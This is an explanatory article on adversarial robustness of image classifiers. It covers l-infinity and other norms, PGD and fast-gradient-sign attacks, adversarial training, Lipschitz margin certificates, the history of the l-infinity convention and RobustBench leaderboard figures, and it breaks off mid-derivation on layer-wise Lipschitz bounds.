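# The l-infinity norm as the measure of adversarial robustness, and whether that robustness carries over to Wasserstein and perceptual distances

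## What do adversarial examples, norms and Lipschitz bounds mean?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "lorry". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two photographs, reprinted in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, look the same to a person.

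Whether a classifier resists such tampering depends on how much tampering the attacker may do. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. It usually consists of a distance and a limit on that distance, called the budget and written ε (epsilon). Researchers also have to decide what the attacker knows. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes complete access to the network and all its parameters. Even without this access, an attacker can often train a substitute model, find images that fool it, and use the same images against the real target.

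Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A robust accuracy of 60% means little on its own, because the same network might score 90% with a quarter of the budget and 0% with four times as much.

### Measuring a change to an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all, each usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The perturbation, δ, is the altered list minus the original. Four measures of its size are common, and the table shows them for two perturbations of an image with only four values.

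| Measure | What it takes | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | δ = (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| l-infinity | largest absolute change | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The l-infinity norm makes no distinction between the two perturbations, though the second has more than twice the l1 size of the first. Under an l-infinity budget an attacker may alter every value in the image at once, as long as no single value moves too far. An l0 budget works the other way round, limiting how many values change and leaving the size of each change free. (Strictly, l0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double the count. Carlini and Wagner also count a colour pixel once, even if all three of its colour values change.) The l1 and l2 norms belong to a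 single family, the p-norms,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the l-infinity norm is the limit of this expression as p grows, because the largest entry comes to swamp the rest.

The norms constrain one another. For a perturbation with d values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the square of the largest entry is one of the terms in the l2 sum. The right-hand one holds because the sum has d terms, none larger than that square. It becomes an equality only when every value changes by the same amount, as in the last column of the table, where 0.08 is √4 times 0.04. By similar reasoning, the l1 norm lies between the l2 norm and d times the l-infinity norm.

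The gap between the two sides is large for real images because d is large. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have d = 3,072. Researchers often test on them with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, meaning eight of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. The square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so this budget permits an l2 change of up to 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so even a smaller l-infinity budget of 4/255 permits an l2 change of up to about 6.1.

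These figures matter when a result in one norm is used in place of a result in another. A proof that no l-infinity change of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) can alter a classifier's label for a CIFAR-10 image also covers every l2 change of up to 0.031. An l2 proof would have to reach a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole l-infinity budget. The inequalities alone therefore give a valid guarantee in the other norm, but it is usually too small to be of much use.

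### Attacks and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method of searching a budget for a change that fools a network. It starts from a random point within the budget and uses the gradient of the loss, the quantity that measures how wrong the network's answer is, to work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. Then it takes a step, moving every value by a small fixed amount α in the harmful direction. After the step comes the projection: any value now further than ε from its original goes back to the limit. Take a pixel value of 0.500, an l-infinity budget of 0.031, steps of 0.01 and, for simplicity, a start at the original image. Three steps upward bring the value to 0.530, a fourth would bring it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. The attack repeats this many times, often from several random starts.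 In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^t))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss by descending on its negative. A single step of size ε gives the older fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but noted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might still exist.

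Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the network in its current state and then updates the network's weights so that it gives the right labels to the perturbed images. The next batch meets a slightly different network, so the attack starts afresh. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation,

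$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, and the expectation runs over the data. In 2017 their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images, since its decision boundary has to bend around a whole box of allowed changes at each image. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes a further cost, that adversarial training commonly lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

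### Tested and certified robustness

PGD only approximates the inner maximisation. If it finds no adversarial example for an image, there may be none within the budget, or the search may have missed one.

Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks of the day from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, for the l0, l2 and l-infinity distances, and all three succeeded on every image they tried, which showed that the 0.5% was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, observe that stronger attacks had broken defences often enough to put the burden of proof on the defender.

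A certificate meets that burden by proving that no change within the budget alters the prediction. Suppose r is the size of the smallest change that flips a network's label on a given image. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.03 shows that r is at most 0.03, while a failed attack shows nothing about r. A certificate gives a lower bound on r. Across a test set, the true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The certified accuracy may be far below the true figure, because a loose proof can fail even when the network is robust at that budget.

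### The Lipschitz constant and dual norms

One way to obtain a certificate is to bound how steep the network is. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x',$$

where L is the smallest number for which this holds. (Any larger number is still a valid Lipschitz bound.) The definition needs a norm for the input and a norm for the output, and L depends on both. For images the l-infinity constant is typically the one of interest, according to *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025).

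For a single differentiable score g, this constant has a simple form. Move from x to x + δ in a straight line. The total change in g is the average, along the line, of the gradient multiplied by δ, and at every point of the line

$$\nabla g \cdot \delta = \sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\Big|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \|\nabla g\|_1\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

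So the score never changes by more than the largest l1 norm of the gradient times the l-infinity size of the perturbation. No smaller constant will do. Near a point where the gradient's l1 norm is at its largest, take a tiny step in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up where the partial derivative is positive and down where it is negative. Both inequalities then become equalities, to first order. Hence

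$$L_\infty(g) = \sup_x \|\nabla g(x)\|_1 .$$

The l1 norm appears here as the dual of the l-infinity norm. The dual norm of a vector z is the largest value that y · z can take when y has norm at most 1. The l2 norm is its own dual, the dual of l1 is l-infinity, and in general the p-norm and the q-norm are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1. Modern networks rarely have a gradient everywhere, because they are usually built from ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, leaving a kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the rule still holds if one uses the gradients at nearby smooth points when the input is at a kink. The theorem also extends to networks with many outputs.

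A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in its input. For example, a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image might give each of the 3,072 pixel values a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Its l-infinity Lipschitz constant is the l1 norm of the weights, 30.7, and its l2 constant is their l2 norm, 0.55. These constants can't be compared directly, because they measure input changes on different scales. Within an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the score can change by at most 30.7 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. The smallest l2 ball containing that l-infinity ball has radius 1.74, and within it the score can change by at most 0.55 × 1.74, also about 0.96.

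### The margin certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest. The margin m(x) is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. (These are the raw scores, before the final softmax step that turns them into confidences.) Suppose the scores are L-Lipschitz from l-infinity to l-infinity, so that an input change of l-infinity size ε moves no score by more than Lε. In the worst case the top score falls by Lε while a rival rises by Lε, and the gap between them closes by 2Lε. For the top class c and any rival j,

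$$f_c(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - 2L\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|_\infty < \frac{m(x)}{2L}.$$

No perturbation below that size can change the label. Abuduweili and Liu (2024) state the result in this form in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*.

Suppose a network scores a photograph 4.0 for "cat" and 2.8 for "dog", with every other class lower, and its Lipschitz bound L is 12. The margin is 1.2, so the certified radius is 1.2/(2 × 12) = 0.05, or 12.75/255, and no l-infinity change of up to 8/255 can alter the label. If L is 30 instead, the radius shrinks to 0.02, about 5/255, which still covers changes of 4/255 but not 8/255. An adversarial example might then exist at 8/255, but the lack of a certificate doesn't prove that one does.

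The factor of 2 in the formula is specific to the l-infinity norm. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for every p-norm, with a factor of 2^((p − 1)/p), and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the same factor more briefly from dual norms. For l2 the factor is √2, because the squares of the two scores' changes can sum to at most (Lε)², so the scores cannot both change by the full Lε. The factor approaches 2 as p grows.

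Bounding the difference between two scores directly gives a somewhat sharper certificate. If the "cat" score minus the "dog" score has Lipschitz constant k, the dog score cannot overtake the cat score while k times the size of the perturbation is less than the original gap between them. Since k is at most 2L and often smaller, this certificate is never weaker than the one based on L. Huster and colleagues certify their networks this way.

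### Why a robust network can have a large constant

All of this requires knowing L, which is computationally hard to find for a deep network. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approximate the l-infinity Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, and they expected it to be useless for the largest image classifiers.

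An alternative that takes less computation is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. For the l-infinity norm, a layer's bound is the largest l1 norm among the rows of its weight matrix. Huster and colleagues show that the product can be too large, using the absolute value function |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A two-layer network can compute |x| by adding ReLU(x) to ReLU(−x). The first layer has bound 1 and the second, which adds two numbers, has bound 2, so the product is 2. This overestimate arises because the product counts both ReLUs as active together, which never happens, and such errors multiply in a deep network.

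Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured how much each approximation loses on an ordinary network, using the l2 norm. The computed bound on the global constant was about 39.9 times the steepest slope they found. Using the steepest slope near each image instead of the global one improved the estimated radius by only a factor of 1.13. The smallest successful attack was 1.82 times the size of that improved radius. Together, these factors put the certified radius roughly 80 times below the attack. The search may have missed steeper slopes, so the split between the three factors is approximate, but nearly all of the loss came from multiplying the layer bounds.

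Even an exact global Lipschitz constant L can be a poor guide to robustness, partly because it depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes L and every margin ten times larger but leaves the labels unchanged, so only the ratio of margin to L matters for robustness.

A certificate based on the global constant can also understate robustness, because that constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including places far from any image. Suppose a picture has a single pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a classifier gives "white" a score of g and "black" a score of −g. The score g is −1 up to 0.495, climbs in a straight line to +1 at 0.505, and stays there. The slope of that climb is 200, so the margin between the two scores changes at a rate of up to 400. For a pixel at 0.2 the margin is 2, and the global certificate covers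 changes up to 2/400, or 0.005. The label actually holds until the pixel reaches 0.5, a change of 0.3, which is sixty times as large. The classifier is very robust for dark and light pixels because its scores change only in a narrow band between them.

Local Lipschitz constants avoid this problem by considering only a neighbourhood of one input, typically the l-infinity box around it, as in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022). In the one-pixel example, the function is flat everywhere within 0.29 of the pixel, so the local constant there is zero and the certificate covers that whole range. This approach requires a new calculation for every image, and for all but very small networks the calculation gives an upper bound instead of the exact value. Some methods only estimate the constant. The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness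 of Neural Networks* (2018), samples points near the image, takes the dual norm of the gradient at each, and uses the statistics of extreme values to extrapolate to the maximum. The estimate is often closer to the true value than a global bound is, but as Luo and colleagues point out, it is not a certificate, because the function may be steeper between the samples.

Robust classifiers don't have to be steep. Huster and colleagues proved that if images of different classes always lie more than a distance c apart, there is a classifier with Lipschitz constant 2/c that labels all of them correctly and tolerates any change smaller than c/2. They measured that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class in the l-infinity norm. Half of that is about 50/255, six times the usual budget. The classifier in their proof places a cone-shaped score around each known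 image and would probably do badly on new ones. When they trained small networks on handwritten digits with a penalty on the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds, the certified region grew at first. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped enlarging the region, well short of what the theorem allows.

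## Why did researchers choose the l-infinity norm?

Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. Their attack looked for the closest image, by l2 distance, that a network would put in a chosen wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues switched to the l-infinity norm a year later. Papernot and colleagues favoured l0. Their attack finds the pixels that matter most to the target class and changes them one at a time. They first argued for the security of defensive distillation mainly in terms of l0, then argued in a follow-up paper that it was secure under l-infinity.

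Carlini and Wagner, who give this history, attacked distillation under all three measures and declined to say which was best. They wrote that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and left the search for a better one to future work. They also mention an argument that l-infinity is the optimal choice, citing a book chapter by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow. Later, *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) adopted the norm partly because it "is considered as the optimal choice" and partly because many other papers use it, but didn't explain what it is optimal for.

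### Changes too small to record

An 8-bit image file stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value changed from 120 to 120.4 is rounded back to 120 when the file is saved. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is not rational for a classifier to treat two images differently when every change between them is too small for the sensor or the file to record. If the classes are well separated, the label should stay the same whenever ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single value, is less than ε, the precision of the data.

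This reasoning leads to the l-infinity norm because rounding acts on each value separately. A perturbation vanishes only if every entry is small enough, so whether it vanishes depends on its largest entry. The l2 norm can't determine this, because a change with an l2 size of 0.1 might raise a single value by about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, or it might move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by less than half a step each.

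Networks failed at this limit. The noise that made a network label the panda a gibbon was one step in size. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a classifier for the large photographs in ImageNet, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

But most research uses much larger budgets. The usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet are eight and four recordable steps, so rounding to 8 bits does not erase these changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues themselves used a budget of 0.25, or about 64 steps. They justified this budget by arguing that each pixel in a digit means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with shifts of up to about half the range, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This reasoning is sensible for digits but doesn't apply to photographs, where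 the intermediate shades hold much of the information.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the l-infinity norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". They objected that it ignores how many pixels change. A shift of ε in the top left corner has the same l-infinity size as a shift of ε across the whole picture, although people see the second as a bigger change. They suggested the l1 or l2 norm instead, but thought the choice mattered little in practice, except for its effect on the direction in which an attacker moves. The precision argument does not resolve their objection once the budget is larger than the precision, because it shows only that changes smaller than one step should be harmless, not how to compare larger changes.

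### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues had a second reason for the norm, which came from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist at all. Take a linear score w · x, in which each pixel value x_i has a weight w_i. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, the sum of w_i δ_i over all the values. As in the derivation of the l-infinity Lipschitz constant, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

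$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad \text{with a shift of } \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute weight. The shift grows with n, while the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

Suppose every weight is +0.02 or −0.02 and ε is 0.03. The table gives the shift for three image sizes, and the typical shift from random-sign noise of the same magnitude.

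| Number of values | l-infinity size | l2 size | Shift, signs matched to weights | Typical shift, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.03 | 1.7 | 1.84 | 0.033 |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 colour) | 0.03 | 11.6 | 90.3 | 0.23 |

Random noise does little because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel, and their total typically grows only with the square root of n. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise also helps little in training. Their digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples at a budget of 0.25. Training it on images with random noise of ±0.25 reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, whereas training it on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

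Deep networks are not linear, but those with ReLUs are linear in pieces, as lecture notes from MIT point out, and a network may behave almost linearly over the short distances an attacker travels. Near an image x, the loss J is then roughly J(x) + ∇J · δ. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

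This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used to make the panda image. It needs one gradient calculation per image. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the formula gives the exact worst case. A logistic regression model that misclassified 1.6% of 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of them when attacked with a budget of 0.25. For deep networks the formula is an approximation, and Carlini and Wagner stress that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change. Kurakin and colleagues soon replaced the single step with several smaller ones, clipping the total change at ε. PGD works the same way but starts from a random point.

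Tanay and Griffin disputed the dimension argument. As an image gains pixels, the shift w · δ grows, but so does the original score w · x, so the ratio between them need not change. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many, and trained a linear classifier on each version to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an l2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both equal a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra resolution had not made the digits easier to attack.

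Their result holds when the same picture is enlarged, so that the strokes and the weights that detect them grow together. If the signs of the weights had no relation to the image, the original score would grow only with the square root of n, more slowly than the change an attacker could make to it. Even so, high dimension is not enough by itself to make a classifier fragile.

A survey, *Security Matters* (2018), raises a different objection. Attacks limited by l0 can fool networks by changing only a few pixels, so tiny changes don't need to accumulate over many dimensions. This is true, but an l0 attacker may turn a black pixel white, and a few large changes like that can shift the same sum as much as thousands of small ones.

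The linear account fits the l2 norm just as well. The worst l2 perturbation of a linear score is a multiple of w, and when all the weights have the same magnitude, as in the table, it matches the perturbation from the sign formula. Accumulation therefore explains how a faint pattern can overturn a prediction, but not why one should measure the pattern by its largest entry.

### Keeping the true label fixed

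The word "optimal" comes from "Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks", a chapter in *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, edited by Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow (2023 in paperback). Goodfellow made a case for l-infinity in lectures from the same period. One of them, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), which lists the chapter among its sources, showed three perturbations, each with an l2 size of 3.96. One turned the image into a genuine example of another class, one was random noise that left the class unchanged, and one turned the image into rubbish that belonged to no class. An l2 budget of 3.96 therefore includes changes that make the old label wrong, and a network would be right to change its answer in those cases. Goodfellow added that 3.96 was small and that researchers typically used 7, the l2 size of changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25.

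Goodfellow (2018) explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that researchers would ideally test a classifier on any input an attacker might send, but people would have to label each one, which is slow and expensive. Researchers can instead start from a labelled test image, change it within a budget, and assume that the label still applies. A good norm for this purpose has a budget that covers as much of the space of images as possible without including images whose true class is different. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that budgets are meant to keep changes imperceptible.

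To compare the norms, he looked for MNIST digits with different labels that lay close together, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared the distances between these digits with the distance from a 4 to the same 4 with random noise added.

| Pair of images | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest by l0: a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| Closest by l1: a 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
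| Closest by l2: a 4 and a 9 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest by l-infinity: a 4 and a 9 | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from the original in l0, l1 and l2 than some digits of different classes are from each other. The l-infinity norm is the only one of the four under which the noisy 4 is closer to the original than any two digits with different labels are to each other. This is because turning a 4 into a 9 means drawing in a stroke, which changes a few pixels from white to black. An l2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on those few pixels, while an l-infinity limit of 0.3 keeps each pixel from moving even a third of the way from white to black.

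*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already criticised a version of this comparison from a 2015 lecture, in which Goodfellow compared an l2 budget of 3.96 with an l-infinity budget of 3.96/28, or 0.1414. By the norm inequalities, every image within the l-infinity budget is also within the l2 budget, so the l-infinity budget could only look safer. The l-infinity box also fills only a tiny share of the l2 ball's volume, and that share shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows.

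The paper proposed comparing regions of equal volume instead. In high dimensions, a box that allows changes of ε in each value has the same volume as an l2 ball of radius

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{e\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{n} \;\approx\; 0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

On this basis, an l2 budget of 3.96 on MNIST should be compared with an l-infinity budget of about 0.3. Goodfellow's stated aim was to cover as much volume as possible, so comparing the norms at equal volume is a fair test by his own standard, and l-infinity passes that test on his later figures. A box with a budget of 0.3 has the same volume as an l2 ball of radius 4.1. The closest digits with different labels are 2.83 apart by l2, well inside the ball, but 0.76 apart by l-infinity, well outside the box. The 2015 paper also predicted that l-infinity would be the better choice for digits, because the images are nearly black and white.

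It also described a case where the ranking reverses. A classifier has to tell a basketball from a football in pale pictures, where the markings have a brightness of about 0.9 on a background of 1. All the images are within 0.11 of one another in the l-infinity norm, so an attacker with a budget of 0.11 can erase one object and draw the other, or even an umbrella. An l2 ball of the same volume contains neither of these altered pictures. A limit on the l-infinity norm therefore preserves the label only if the features that define a class stand out strongly from their surroundings.

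The pale balls are an artificial example, and ordinary photographs of different classes seem to be much farther apart than the usual budgets. Huster and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 from any image of another class, about twelve times the usual 8/255. But these distances are only between photographs in the dataset, so they don't rule out a faint change that alters what a picture shows, such as a change to the number on a distant road sign.

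In 2018, Goodfellow conceded that the l-infinity norm was relevant mainly to recognising objects in images, and that l0 and l1 could do better in other examples. He mostly wanted to discourage the use of l2. He described attacks within a norm budget as a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is simple to state and hard to win, but a poor model of what real attackers do. The claim that the l-infinity norm was "optimal" was thus much narrower than later citations suggest. It concerned how to reuse labels in an experiment, and he said the aim was not to find a good model of human perception.

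### Local changes and resolution

The same per-pixel limit also matters for photographs. The standard l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within that budget, an attacker can change one colour value by half its full range, which leaves a visible dot, or change all 3,072 values by 0.009 each, which is about two steps on the 0–255 scale. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the dot but still permits faint changes everywhere at once.

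Another problem with l2 is that, as *Security Matters* observes, distance builds up across dimensions, so the size of the input affects how noticeable a given distance is. An l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about a third of the smallest recordable step, which rounding would remove. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps, whatever the image's size.

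However, dividing the l2 size by the square root of the number of values removes much of this advantage. The result is the root-mean-square change per value, which doesn't grow with resolution either. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported their l2 results in this form in 2013, and Tanay and Griffin's small and large digits needed nearly the same change by this measure. But a root-mean-square budget for a large image still allows an attacker to repaint a small patch completely, so the argument that l-infinity prevents such concentrated changes still holds.

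### Steps, clipping and boxes

The l-infinity norm is also easy to compute with, especially when an attack works within a fixed budget. As in PGD, the best first-order step is the sign of the gradient times a constant, and clipping each value brings the image back within the budget. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and a single clipping operation can enforce both limits because each one restricts every value to a range. With a budget of 0.031, for example, a value that starts at 0.98 is clipped to the range from 0.949 to 1.

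The other norms are only a little harder to work with. The best l2 step is the gradient rescaled to length ε, and the best l1 step puts the whole budget on the single value with the steepest gradient. An l2 attack can return to its budget by shrinking the perturbation, but the image's values must also stay between 0 and 1, and shrinking and then clipping doesn't generally give the nearest permitted image.

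The l2 norm is more convenient for an attacker who wants the smallest successful change and has no budget fixed in advance. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the squared l2 distance and the network's loss for the target class. The squared l2 distance is smooth, and every pixel contributes to it. The l-infinity distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so an optimiser that tries to reduce it directly gets information about only one pixel at a time.

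Certification gives a stronger reason to like boxes. The images within an l-infinity budget are exactly those in which each value lies in its own interval, and intervals are easy to pass through a network. Take two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.2, each of which may change by 0.03, and two units in the first layer:

$$h = x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.1, \qquad k = -x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.5 .$$

At the original values, h is 0.2 and k is 0.4. The weights of each have an l1 norm of 3, so each can move by up to 3 × 0.03, or 0.09. The exact ranges are therefore 0.11 to 0.29 for h and 0.31 to 0.49 for k. Both units are always positive, so ReLUs leave them unchanged. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.42 to 0.78, although the true sum is always 0.6 because the two pixel values cancel. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats h and k as independent, when h in fact rises exactly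 when k falls. In a deep network, this kind of error can accumulate until the bounds are useless, so a box is usually a poor description of the later layers even though it describes the input exactly. Networks with built-in l-infinity Lipschitz bounds are one response to this problem.

Convenience still influences which norm researchers use. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method to measure how far images lie from a network's decision boundary, although its theory of volumes uses the l2 norm. It argues that switching norms would only multiply the results by a constant. This is plausible when gradients spread over the pixels in a similar way everywhere. For a linear boundary, though, the ratio of l2 distance to l-infinity distance is the l1 norm of the weights divided by their l2 norm. This ratio ranges from 1,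 when a single pixel matters, to √n, when all n pixels matter equally. Changing the norm could therefore reverse the ranking of two networks that rely on different numbers of pixels.

### From convention to benchmark

None of these arguments shows that l-infinity is the best norm for photographs at a budget of 8/255. Researchers now use it in large part because others do. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues made PGD within an l-infinity budget the basis of adversarial training, and their 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 gave others a result to improve on. Published attacks still varied in strength, and many defences failed when someone tested them properly. AutoAttack reduced this problem by combining four attacks that need no tuning by the user, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to rank networks under identical conditions.

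RobustBench began with l-infinity and l2 because researchers already studied those two norms most. Its main leaderboard is for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) described as its most commonly reported task. Researchers who test a new defence with another norm or budget have few published results to compare it with, which gives them a reason to use the usual norm and budget, whatever they think of the norm.

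In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust networks on RobustBench in July 2026, 166 of them in l-infinity tracks. Bunzel also compared their accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks of the same architecture, or of a closely related one when no figure existed for the exact architecture.

| Images | Budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
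|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

By the equal-volume rule, an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an l-infinity budget of only 4.8/255. The networks in the l2 row therefore face a weaker attacker, as Bunzel also notes, so their higher scores don't mean that l2 robustness is easier to achieve.

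The leading CIFAR-10 network in his count, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An attacker can therefore overturn about 18 correct answers in every 100 images by changing each pixel value by at most eight steps out of 255. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same unaltered images. The record is not very recent, since the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024.

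For ImageNet at 4/255, the leaderboard's best score was just under 60% in early 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised the record by 11.4 points, to about 71%, with the same norm and budget. It did so by training a larger vision transformer on far more data, the roughly one billion web images in DataComp-1B.

Recent work still treats l-infinity as the default. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence at 8/255 unless otherwise stated, and uses the l-infinity form of even the Carlini and Wagner attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, tests ten networks from the l-infinity leaderboard but adds attacks in other norms, and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across them.

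## How is an l-infinity Lipschitz bound built into a network?

The margin certificate requires an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, but for ordinary networks the bounds that are quick to compute are usually far too large. Many researchers therefore design the network so that its constant is at most 1 whatever weights it learns, then train it to produce large margins.

### Row sums and the product of layers

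A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias, which has no effect on differences. Each output is a linear score, so its l-infinity constant is the l1 norm of its row of weights. The layer's exact constant is the largest of these row sums,

$$\|W\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}| ,$$

the l-infinity operator norm of W. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. If one layer magnifies a change at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two together magnify it at most sixfold. For n layers,

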